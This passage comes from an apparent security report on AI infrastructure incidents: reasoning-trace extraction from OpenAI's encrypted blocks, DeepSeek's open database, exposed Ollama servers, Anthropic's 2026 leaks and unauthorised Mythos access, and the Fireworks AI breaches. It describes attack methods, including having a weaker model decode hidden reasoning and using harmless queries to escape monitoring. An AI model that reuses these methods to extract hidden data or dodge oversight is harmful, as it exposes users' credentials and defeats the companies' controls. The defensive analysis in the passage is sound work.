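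The interfaces showed customers only the highest few scores, but customers could raise the scores of tokens they chose and so gradually collect the rest. The restrictions that followed made the attack harder but also took useful information away from honest customers.

In this example, W has one billion weights, which would be 0.1% of the trillion-parameter model from the section on Anthropic. The thief could not run W as a language model. The method does not work on the earlier layers, because their effect on the scores is not a simple multiplication.

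### OpenAI's stored reasoning

Many recent models write long reasoning before they answer. Providers hide it partly because competitors could use it to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have sent the reasoning to the customer's program in encrypted form to avoid storing it themselves. The program returns the encrypted block with the next request, so the model can continue where it stopped.

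In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that these blocks were not tied to one conversation or customer, and that many also worked with other models from the same provider. They gave blocks from a powerful model to a weaker one with fewer safeguards and got it to write out the contents. This worked with models from all three companies.

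The flaw also put customers' data at risk, because developers had published session records without knowing what the encrypted blocks contained. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from public collections and found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. An attacker needed a copy of a block, so the flaw did not expose conversations that had never left the customer's or provider's systems.

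The protections OpenAI added in August 2026 did not cover compaction, a feature that condenses a long conversation into another encrypted item. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*, the security company Xint put GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning into such an item and had two older OpenAI models repeat it. Xint published its findings on 26 October and said that OpenAI had confirmed the flaw, fixed it three days earlier and paid a $6,000 reward. Xint's post contained no statement from OpenAI, and Infosecurity Magazine had asked OpenAI for comment.

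OpenAI had already acknowledged the wider problem in a post on 30 September, which Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes. The company confirmed weaknesses that researchers had reported in compaction and in the movement of reasoning between models. It also said that in July more than 4,000 users had made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning, and that people associated with the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI were central to the campaign. OpenAI did not say how many attempts had succeeded. It said that nobody had broken the encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations.

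This is accurate about the encryption, but attackers could still read a developer's password if it was in a published block. They did not need to break the encryption because OpenAI's own service decrypted the blocks for them.

Stolen reasoning can help a competitor train a model to imitate some of the original's abilities. It does not contain the original's weights, and Xint did not report training a model on the reasoning it extracted. Customers face a more urgent risk from the records they have already published. OpenAI's fixes cannot undo earlier decoding, so developers who shared such records should replace any passwords and API keys the model might have seen.

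## DeepSeek's open database and other servers left without a password

In January 2025 anyone could read messages that users had sent to DeepSeek's chatbot, because the Chinese AI company had left a database of its logs open to the internet without a password. DeepSeek's R1 model had just made it famous, so the security company Wiz checked how well it protected its systems from outsiders. According to Fortune (2025), Wiz found the database "within minutes".

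### How Wiz found the database

Wiz first searched for web addresses ending in deepseek.com and found about 30 that were reachable from the internet. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot's website and the API documentation. The researchers then tried ports other than 80 and 443, the two that websites normally use. Ports are the numbered channels through which a machine offers different services. Two DeepSeek addresses also responded on ports 8123 and 9000, which led to ClickHouse, an open-source database that companies often use for logs.

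ClickHouse has a web page where users can type database commands, and DeepSeek's copy ran them without requiring a login. One command listed the tables, including one called log_stream. It held more than a million entries, the oldest from 6 January, with chat messages in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

A visitor had full control of the database. Depending on its settings, they might also have been able to read passwords and other files on the server, and from there reach more of DeepSeek's systems. Wiz did not test this, because it only examined what the database contained.

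DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so its users' conversations and its credentials were more attractive to a thief than the weights. Like the patients' letters in the section on vLLM, these text records are small enough to send out quickly even under a limit on outgoing data.

Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online* reports that Wiz did not know whom to warn, so it wrote to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says* quotes Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, as saying it took "less than an hour".

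It is unclear how long the database had been open before that. The date of the oldest entry may not be the date when outsiders could first read the database. Luttwak believed that others had discovered it too, because it was so easy to find, but Wiz published no evidence that anyone had copied the data. DeepSeek might be able to find out whether anyone did from its connection records, if it kept any and no intruder deleted them.

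This was a misconfiguration because ClickHouse's settings allowed the access. A password or a firewall rule would have kept strangers out, but a software update would not have. Wiz did not say which setting was wrong, or whether somebody had changed a safe setting or left an unsafe one in place.

### How many model servers are open

Many people who run models on their own machines make the same mistake. They often use Ollama, a free program that downloads open models and serves them through an API. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the scanning company Censys and published in early 2026, counted 175,108 Ollama servers reachable from the internet.

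That figure includes every server the researchers saw at least once in 293 days. They saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much the count depends on the method. Every day for a year, they tried Ollama's default port on all public IPv4 addresses (the older and more common type) and asked each server that responded for its list of models. They found 152,137 addresses over the year but only 16,059 on the last day. Half the addresses appeared on five days or fewer. One machine can also be counted several times, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time.

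Counts for a single day can be too high or too low. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 servers, then removed about half because they offered so many unrelated services that they were probably honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers. More than a quarter of the servers were not on the default port, so Xu and colleagues' daily figure is probably too low in that respect. Censys also sent two harmless questions to the remaining servers, and only about 1,500 answered either one.

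Some counts rely on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack (2026) reported about 25,000 servers in April 2026, compared with 1,139 in a Shodan search in September 2025. Most of the apparent increase probably came from improvements in Shodan's coverage, because Xu and colleagues' daily count grew by only 53% in a year.

The table also includes counts from LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) and longform.social (2026), and a much higher figure from Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), which does not explain how the company obtained it.

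| Source | Period | Open Ollama servers | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 | All servers seen at least once |
| Xu and colleagues | February 2025 to February 2026 | 152,137 | All addresses seen at least once, default port only |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | 10,600 | All ports, without probable honeypots |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 | Servers open at the time |
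| Xu and colleagues | 13 February 2026 | 16,059 | One day, default port only |
| longform.social | 11 May 2026 | 25,000–30,000 | Shodan and Censys results |
| Cyera | May 2026 | About 300,000 | Not stated |

Counts with a known method suggest that 10,000 to 30,000 Ollama servers are open at any one time. Ollama is one of many such programs, and *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) found 320,102 public services across 15 of them, though some may have been public on purpose.

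An outsider can run models on an open Ollama server at the owner's expense, delete them, or copy any that the owner has fine-tuned. Criminals also resell access to such servers, which the section on stolen API keys covers.

SentinelLABS found that over 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which lets a model send other software requests to run code or look up files. It considered this the most serious risk because a stranger might obtain the API keys in a company's source code by asking its model for them. But the 48% figure is based on the servers' descriptions of their models. Ollama passes a model's requests to a separate program, which determines whether to carry them out, and a scan does not show whether such a program is connected. The share of servers on which a stranger could run code is therefore unknown and probably much lower.

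### How a private server becomes public

Ollama installed directly on a computer listens by default on the address 127.0.0.1, so it accepts connections only from that computer. To use the model from a second device, the owner can set OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on all the computer's network connections. A home router often still blocks connections from outside, but on a rented cloud server with a public address and no firewall, the same setting opens Ollama to the whole internet.

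Some setup guides tell users to make Ollama reachable from other machines. Drupal's *How to set up a provider*, a guide to connecting a website to Ollama, shows how to open Ollama's port in the firewall and then start Ollama on 0.0.0.0. These steps may be needed for the connection to work, but on a public server they also let in strangers.

Many others run Ollama in a Docker container. Ollama's standard Docker command makes its port available on all the host machine's network connections, even if the user never types 0.0.0.0. Docker warns that publishing a port this way is "insecure by default" and explains that adding 127.0.0.1 to the command limits access to the host machine. The two ways of installing Ollama may explain why Cyera says it listens on all connections by default, while Ollama's documentation gives the default as 127.0.0.1 only.

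Ollama has no built-in login for its API, though LeakIX traces requests for one to October 2023. In September 2024 Ollama's founder turned down working code for a password check and recommended putting a proxy in front of the server instead. A proxy works well and lets companies use the login system they already have. LeakIX argues that most users just want to run a model and will never set up a proxy, so the developers should provide a safe default.

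The history of other software supports LeakIX's position. The database Redis used to accept outside connections without a password, and attackers broke into thousands of servers running it. In 2016 its developers added a mode that refuses such connections unless the operator explicitly allows them. MongoDB's developers also changed its defaults after attackers wiped more than 27,000 open databases in January 2017 and demanded ransoms.

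Attackers are looking for open model servers. Decoys run by the security company GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Most seemed to be attempts to find weaknesses for later use.

### When an open server also has a software flaw

A vulnerability in Ollama that became public in May 2026 was far more dangerous on open servers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes how an attacker could use a specially made model file to steal data from the server's memory.

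A model file records how many numbers each part of the model contains. If a file lists a million numbers for one part but contains only a thousand, a vulnerable version of Ollama converting it to a more compact format will read past the thousand and copy whatever comes next in memory into the new model. That memory could include other users' conversations, system prompts, and API keys stored in environment variables.

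The attack takes three requests. The attacker uploads the file, asks Ollama to create a model from it, and then asks Ollama to send the model to a server the attacker controls. The first two requests use the flaw, and the third uses Ollama's normal feature for sharing models. Blocking outgoing connections to unapproved addresses would stop the data from leaving by this route, even on a server with the flaw.

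The vulnerability has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10, but the risk depends on who can reach the server. If Ollama accepts connections only from its own computer, an attacker generally needs access to that computer first. If it requires a login, the attacker needs an account. On an open server, anyone on the internet can send the three requests. For example, a clinic that runs its own model to keep patients' letters private might expose them to strangers by copying the wrong command.

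LeakIX had pointed out three months earlier that when an Ollama server requires no login, anyone who can connect to it can immediately exploit any flaw later found in Ollama that can be triggered through its API.

*Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the developers had fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 on 25 February, more than two months before it became public. Operators who updated regularly were already protected from it, but people who leave a server open often also neglect updates. Xu and colleagues tracked addresses running versions with one of five earlier flaws. By the end of the study, only 0.43% to 2.90% of them had upgraded, depending on the flaw. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, and some of their owners may have upgraded at a new address.

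The most common version that year was 0.1.33, from 2024, which has a known flaw that allows remote code execution. LeakIX estimated that about 1,000 of the 12,269 open servers it found were vulnerable.

### Controls that catch an open server

Safe defaults protect people who never think about security. If a database refuses outside connections until somebody sets a password, an operator can expose it only by deliberately turning that protection off. Such a default would have prevented DeepSeek's mistake if somebody had left the original settings in place, but not if they had disabled the protection to get something working. A safe default also has to cover the setting that people actually use. Docker version 28 blocks traffic to unpublished ports but leaves published ports open, so Ollama's standard command, which publishes a port, is as risky as before.

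Many companies keep their server settings in text files, and a second person reviews each change before a program applies it. A reviewer at DeepSeek could have noticed that the database accepted connections from anywhere without a password. However, the review only covers systems set up through those files. One of the two addresses Wiz found was dev.deepseek.com, which suggests a development system. Developers often set these up by hand, and if they did so here, nobody would have reviewed the settings.

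A program can also check settings automatically. Tenable's *Ensure that incoming container traffic is bound to a specific host interface* describes a rule that would flag Ollama's standard Docker command. The rule helps only if the check covers the machine and somebody acts on the result, or if the company blocks any change that fails the check.

A firewall around the whole network can refuse all incoming connections except those to approved services. At DeepSeek, it could have let visitors reach the chatbot on port 443 while blocking ports 8123 and 9000. This would have been the most reliable way to prevent the exposure, because it would have worked even if the person who set up the database had forgotten every other precaution. It fails if employees can easily add exceptions or if they put a server on a cloud account the firewall does not cover.

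Companies can also scan their own addresses from outside, as Wiz did with DeepSeek's. A daily scan would very likely have found the database within a day of its exposure, though an attacker could have found it first. The scan has to cover all ports, since DeepSeek's database and a quarter of the Ollama servers were on unusual ones. It also has to identify the program that responds, because an open port alone does not show what is running, as *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) points out for model servers. Companies that do not want to run their own scans can sign up for the free reports described in Shadowserver's *Network Reporting*, which draw on daily scans of the internet.

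Hobbyists and small companies are unlikely to do any of this. Xu and colleagues therefore suggest that cloud companies look for open Ollama servers on their networks and warn the customers who run them. Ten providers accounted for almost 47% of the observations in their study, so a few companies could reach many of the owners. They would have to keep scanning, because about 6% of the open addresses are new each day. Cloud companies can't help people who run Ollama at home. In SentinelLABS's count, 56% of the servers were on the networks of telecom companies, which include home internet providers.

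## Anthropic's disclosures of 2026: simple mistakes at a company with strong weight security

In March 2026 anyone could read some of Anthropic's unpublished drafts without a password, much as anyone could read DeepSeek's logs the year before. Within four weeks the company had also mistakenly published the source code of one of its main products and was investigating a report that outsiders were using a model reserved for selected companies. Anthropic already had egress limits and two-party authorisation for its model weights, and there is no public evidence that any weights left its systems.

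### Drafts in the website's content system

Anthropic's staff prepare website posts in a content management system (CMS), which also stores images and documents. This system answered requests from anyone, without a login, so outsiders could see material that the company had not put on its site. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that uploaded files were public unless somebody marked them private, and that Anthropic seemed to have forgotten to do this for some of them.

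Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who reviewed the material for Fortune, counted nearly 3,000 files that had never appeared on the site. Many were old logos and banners, but the files also included plans for a private retreat for European chief executives and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

The most sensitive file was a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reports that the draft described the model as expensive to run and far ahead of its rivals at hacking, and said it would go first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their defences. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing its most capable model so far, with advances in cybersecurity among other areas, but the comparison with rivals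 comes only from the draft.

An independent technical account, iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, identifies the CMS as Sanity. By default, Sanity lets anyone read content that its users have marked as published, because many websites load their text directly into visitors' browsers. Anthropic's server assembled its pages, so the company did not need this open access but had left it on. The account suggests that somebody may have marked the Mythos post as published in Sanity before the website had a page to show it. If so, the post would have looked unpublished to anyone who checked the site.

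The draft dated from 13 March, and Fortune alerted Anthropic on 26 March, so strangers may have been able to read it for almost two weeks. Anthropic then closed off the files, but its first fix was incomplete. Sanity keeps old versions of documents, so iter.ca's author could still retrieve the deleted post by requesting an earlier version. The author emailed Anthropic at ten that evening and had a reply within nine minutes. By the next morning, the company had blocked all access without a login.

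Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. It also said the drafts did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture. The software worked as designed, so this was a misconfiguration that a different setting would have prevented.

### The source code of Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on customers' computers, so Anthropic has to give them a copy, which it does through npm, a public website for sharing software packages. Before a release, a bundler turns the readable source code into compact code that people struggle to follow. It can also create a source map, which links the compact code back to the original and helps developers trace errors. A company that wants to keep its source code private has to leave this map out of the package.

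Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map file. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the map gave access to nearly 2,000 files with more than 512,000 lines of code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the find on X on 31 March, and people copied the code to the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, so the mistake would have gone unnoticed for about a day at most.

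Anthropic withdrew the version from npm, but by then other users had made more than 40,000 copies of the code on GitHub. The company could not recall those copies, whereas it could close its content system to new readers.

The code contained the harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it does, but not the model itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, notes that competitors could study the harness to improve their own products. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told her that the code might also reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work, which could help capable attackers look for ways around its safeguards.

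Anthropic confirmed that the release contained internal source code and said that it exposed no credentials or sensitive customer data. It called the incident "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". That is fair in that nobody broke in, but the code still became public. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said the cause was a manual release step that the team should have automated better. According to ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated*, he said that his team had made a few improvements and was working on more, but he did not describe them.

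### Outsiders' use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company offered it only to a small group, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so they could repair their systems first. Anthropic also uses outside vendors to help develop and evaluate its models. The vendors' workers need accounts, which should give each person access only to the models their work requires.

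On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

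Extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* describe how the group got in. One member had permission to use certain Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. The group had learned this format from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with training data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces that breach to a compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that a later section covers.

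If this account is right, the permission check failed. The contractor had a valid account, and the system apparently did not check whether that account was allowed to use Mythos. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) quotes a comment that the users reportedly just changed a model name. Leaving a model's name unannounced offers little protection when a company names its models predictably.

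The group reportedly avoided questions about hacking and asked for things like simple websites, so that Anthropic would not notice it. Monitoring for dangerous requests would have found nothing. To detect the group, Anthropic or the vendor would have needed to check whether each person using Mythos was on the list, regardless of what they typed.

Anthropic has confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It told CBS News that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had detected no compromise of its own systems. These statements do not confirm the contractor's role, the guess or the length of the access, and they mention no change to vendors' permissions. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the problem from someone outside the company. Two days after Bloomberg's report, Fortune (2026) repeated the claim that the group still had access,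 so the access may have lasted two weeks or more.

### Why the protections for weights did not help

According to NDTV, the Claude Code source map was a 60 MB file, which would take 48 seconds to pass through the 10 Mbit/s limit in the earlier example. Even a much stricter limit around the weights would not have helped, because the package went out through the normal release process. Employees had also put the drafts into the content system themselves as part of their work, so there were no grounds for a security system to flag either transfer as theft.

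In the Mythos case, the outsiders sent prompts and received answers, which is the normal way to use a hosted model, so the weights did not need to move. Two-party authorisation for access to the weights was irrelevant because nobody had asked for that access.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview describes a rule that rejects operations on sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the person has valid credentials. A similar rule for vendors' accounts could have stopped members of the group from connecting from home. It would have been harder to enforce for contractors who normally work from home, and it would not have stopped someone who let the others use an approved computer.

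Anthropic still had good reason to protect the weights most strictly, because it can cut off an unauthorised account and examine its records but can do neither with a stolen copy. The drafts also needed to stay secret only briefly, since Anthropic announced Mythos 12 days after Fortune's report. But people with unauthorised access to a restricted model can do harm before they are cut off. This group said it only wanted to try new models. A criminal group with the same access could have spent those two weeks looking for flaws in banks' or hospitals' software, although its requests would have been easier to notice.

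The same division appeared in October 2026. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents reportedly reached the company's business systems through third-party software. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), outside researchers ran the test, and Anthropic confirmed they had seen some sales, personnel and IT data, including job offers and internal messages. The company said they had not reached its source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

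### Whether "human error" explains the leaks

Anthropic attributed both the content system and Claude Code release incidents to human error. Somebody probably did make a mistake each time. A manager who looks no further for a cause will tell employees to be more careful, or retrain the person responsible. This may help for a while, but the next tired or hurried employee can still make the same mistake with the same result.

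The psychologist James Reason, whose work influenced safety practice in aviation and medicine, contrasted this "person approach" with a "system approach". Investigators who take the system approach assume that people will slip and look for why the defences failed to stop a slip. In the Claude Code case, they would ask why one missed step was enough to publish half a million lines of code.

Cherny took this side, writing that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and blaming the process, the culture or the infrastructure. Paz's comments to Fortune support both views. He thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards, but also that Anthropic seemed to lack the series of checks usual at large companies. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed the safeguards. This defends the employee but makes the process look worse, because it means a package containing the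 source map could pass every check the company had.

An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, and Anthropic removed it. Whatever the company changed afterward did not prevent another release from doing the same thirteen months later.

Adding a check usually prevents more leaks than asking employees to take greater care. As a hypothetical example, suppose an employee forgets a step once in 500 releases, and the company publishes 250 releases a year. The company can expect a leak about every two years. If the employee becomes twice as careful, it can expect one about every four years. If the company instead adds an automatic check that catches 99% of the mistakes, it can expect one about every 200 years. The benefit is smaller if the same cause can make both the employee and the check fail, for example if one wrong setting adds the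 source map and also turns the check off.

Under the system approach, nobody in particular may feel responsible for changing a faulty process, so a company still needs a named person with the time and authority to change it. The approach also does not excuse everyone. If Bloomberg's report is accurate, the contractor in the Mythos case knowingly let others use access meant for work. The error was giving the contractor's account more access than it needed, and the person who set up the permissions may never have made a decision about Mythos.

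### Checks before publication and access

Different checks would have been needed for each case, and none of the following covers all three.

| Check | Drafts in the content system | Claude Code source | Use of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the finished package | No effect | Would have caught the source map | No effect |
| Private by default | Would have kept the drafts closed | Little effect, since the package has to be public | Would have kept Mythos closed to vendors without specific permission |
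| Second approver for publication | Helps only if staff know that they are publishing | Helps if the approver sees the list of files | No effect |
| Expiry of contractors' access | No effect | No effect | Helps if the contractor's work had ended |

A package check has to examine the exact files that customers will download, because the bundler creates the source map after any review of the source code. A program can compare the finished package with a list of permitted files and stop the release if it finds anything else. A list of forbidden files is weaker, since somebody has to think of every dangerous type in advance. Checking for an unexpected jump in package size is also useful, and might well have caught a 60 MB source map.

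Companies can also limit the damage if the check fails. ITPro reports that the source files were believed to be in a Cloudflare storage area. If the map only pointed there, requiring a login for that storage would have kept the code private even after the map became public. NDTV instead describes the map itself as the source of the leak. In that case, only keeping the map out of the package would have protected the code.

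Users of a content system that is private by default have to make each image or document public before a web page can load it. A company can avoid most of this work by keeping drafts in a separate, closed system and copying only the final versions to the public one on the day of publication. This also keeps earlier drafts out of the public system.

A second approver is most useful when they have something specific to check. An approver who sees only the version number of a software release will probably approve it, but one who sees that it contains a new 60 MB file has a reason to ask about the file. In the content system, possibly nobody asked for approval, because uploading a file did not feel like publishing it.

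IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) recommends quickly expiring credentials for vendors' accounts, regular reviews of who has access, and records of which model each person used. It also advises companies to remove contractors' access as carefully as they do for their main systems. It is unclear how much expiry would have helped here. Bloomberg's source described contract work that the person had done, which may have been over, while The Next Web describes the person as still employed by a contractor. If the person was still working, an account that expired at the end of the contract would not have stopped them. Stopping them would have required a separate permission for Mythos, which the contractor would not have had on the day of the announcement.

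## The Fireworks AI breaches of October 2026: stolen credentials and a compromised supplier

A vendor's account reportedly let outsiders use Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. Attackers did far more damage in October 2026, when they twice broke into the systems of Fireworks AI, an American supplier that runs and trains open models for other businesses. Uber, Notion and the coding company Cursor lost data as a result, and at Cursor the attackers went on to distribute malicious software to programmers.

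Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Besides sending prompts, many upload datasets, store fine-tuned models and save the API keys that their jobs use to reach other services. Some also give Fireworks a key to their own storage, so an intruder at Fireworks may be able to read data stored elsewhere.

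### Two ways in

On 6 October Fireworks found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the company's bulletins with its customers' notices, reports that the intruder first reached environment variables in a limited number of customer accounts. These variables belonged to evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs a task, and included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. The intruder therefore had credentials for systems outside Fireworks too.

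By mid-November Fireworks had not said how the intruder obtained the internal credentials, so outsiders could not tell whether the first intrusion began with a software vulnerability, a misconfiguration or human error. Cybernews reported in *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* that the credentials belonged to an employee, a detail that Fireworks' own wording does not include.

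The second intrusion started with a security incident on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, an intruder used the incident to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks noticed the activity the same day. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Claims Journal reprint of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed source who said that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some of which contained customer data.

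Replacing the credentials from the first intrusion might not have prevented the second. A company that hosts a machine can often start programs on it or read its disks without the tenant's passwords, and an intruder who takes over the host may be able to do the same.

Fireworks linked the first intrusion to a criminal group that sells access to language models through stolen credentials, a business the next section covers. Bot Mutiny could not check this claim (*Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses*, 2026). According to Claims Journal, Fireworks did not say who was behind the second intrusion.

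### What Fireworks reported in October and November

Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October, three days after it found the intruder. A month later, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, it published an update that listed many more losses.

| | Bulletin of 9 October | Update of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Internal credentials | Internal credentials; later also the outside cloud company |
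| Customers' secrets | Environment variables of evaluation jobs | Secrets in a limited set of accounts |
| Account data | Not among the reported losses | Addresses, invoices, payment history and balances, but no card numbers |
| Models and datasets | No evidence of access | Datasets and incomplete model weights of certain customers |
| Live requests | No evidence of access | No impact found on the inference product |

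The first bulletin may have been accurate when Fireworks published it, because "no evidence" meant only that the investigators had found none so far. An intruder with valid credentials leaves records that look like an employee's, so investigators have to work out which requests were legitimate. Cybernews reports that Fireworks has since improved its logging and monitoring, although this does not prove that its earlier logs were inadequate.

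It is unclear whether "incomplete" weights means unfinished models or partial copies of finished ones. A partial copy may be useless, but size protects these models less than it protects a leading closed model. Anyone can download the open model they are based on, so a thief may need only the customer's changes to it. At the 10 Mbit/s limit from the earlier example, a 100 MB LoRA adapter would take 80 seconds to transfer.

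A customer who relied only on the first bulletin might have replaced its stored keys without checking its datasets for passwords. Replacing a key is also easy to get wrong. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports Fireworks' warning that deleting a key from its platform does not cancel it, so the customer has to revoke the key at the service that issued it.

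### Uber: driving licences in a store built for the supplier

Uber had set up a cloud storage environment specifically for Fireworks' work. On 7 October an intruder used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of driving licences from it, along with the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from those images. The number of known victims grew as American states published Uber's notices. Whittaker, in *Uber confirms hackers stole thousands of drivers’ license information in data breach*, counted 7,870 people in three states. The later total in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) was more than 149,000.

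The separate environment did limit the damage. Uber told Iowa's attorney general, in a filing quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, that the credentials did not give access to any of its other systems. Uber's cloud security team oversaw the environment and had turned on alerts, but "no alerts were triggered" because the intruder used valid credentials and the usual routes for data.

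An alert based on behaviour might have worked better. If Fireworks normally read each new licence once, a program that reread thousands of old ones would stand out. Uber could also have planted a few fake licences that no real job would open, like the decoys Anthropic uses.

Shorter retention would have reduced the loss whether or not anyone noticed the intruder. The images and extracted text together suggest that Uber was using Fireworks' models to read the licences. If so, Uber could have deleted each image from the shared store once it had the text, and then deleted the text.

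Faster notice might have prevented the theft. Fireworks found the misuse on 6 October, a day before the intruder accessed Uber's data, but did not warn Uber until 9 October, when Uber cut the connection. Investigators rarely know within hours which customers are at risk, so a supplier that waits for certainty will often be too late. It could suspend its connections to all customers' storage as soon as it finds an intruder with internal credentials. This would interrupt some customers' work unnecessarily, but the supplier could restore each connection after checking it.

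According to da Costa's *Hackers Stole Uber Drivers’ License Data Through an AI Vendor*, Uber established on 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal data. It filed its notices with the states four weeks later, on 10 November. In the meantime, drivers who had not heard from Uber had no particular reason to watch for fraud.

### Notion: conversations without names

Notion makes software for notes and documents, with a built-in AI assistant. According to its notice, quoted by Greig, Notion used Fireworks to run open models for the assistant and to sort conversations into categories for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their employees use AI. The attackers obtained transcripts from Insights.

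UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* reports that less than 1% of workspaces were affected. The transcripts did not include authors' names, workspace identifiers or the output of Notion's tools, so a thief would struggle to connect most of them to an account. But they contained everything users had typed. If an employee of the clinic had asked the assistant to shorten a patient's letter, the transcript could have included the patient's name and diagnosis. Transcripts could also have included passwords that users pasted into conversations.

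Notion's account of the damage changed within a week. Fireworks first warned Notion on the evening of 2 November, and Notion initially believed that its files on Fireworks held only synthetic test data. By the next morning it had disconnected from Fireworks and deleted the files, which kept later intruders from taking them but could not remove any copies already made. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the files might include real customers' data. Notion confirmed what the attackers had obtained on 8 November and began telling customers the next day.

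None of the public statements confirms which intrusion exposed the transcripts. The first warning came almost four weeks after the first intrusion and nine days after the second. An earlier warning would have let users replace exposed passwords sooner, but it would not have recovered the conversations.

To count topics, Notion needed only a category for each conversation. It could have removed likely passwords and names before sending the text, and deleted each transcript at Fireworks once it had the category. Notion could also have analysed a small random sample of conversations, but companies with few users would then have received less accurate statistics.

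### Cursor: from one key to an altered extension

Cursor, which SpaceX owns, makes a program for writing code with AI. Its users can add extensions from an online marketplace, including Anthropic's Claude Code. On 29 October the marketplace offered an altered version of that extension, and Cursor disclosed this the next day. The connection to Fireworks was still unconfirmed in early November. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor* (2026), Cursor published a full report on 13 November that traced the attack to an access key it had given Fireworks.

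The key opened a read-only storage area that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The intruder could not change or delete the files there, but only needed to copy them. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* describes the files as records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. Some still contained credentials. A coding assistant reads files and runs commands for a programmer, so passwords can easily end up in its records.

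TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports Cursor's figures that the records came from fewer than 0.05% of users and that the exposed credentials affected fewer than 0.01% of customers. Some of the credentials worked on online tools that Cursor used internally, where the attackers found old code repositories, some customer support data and more credentials, including ones that users had sent to the support team.

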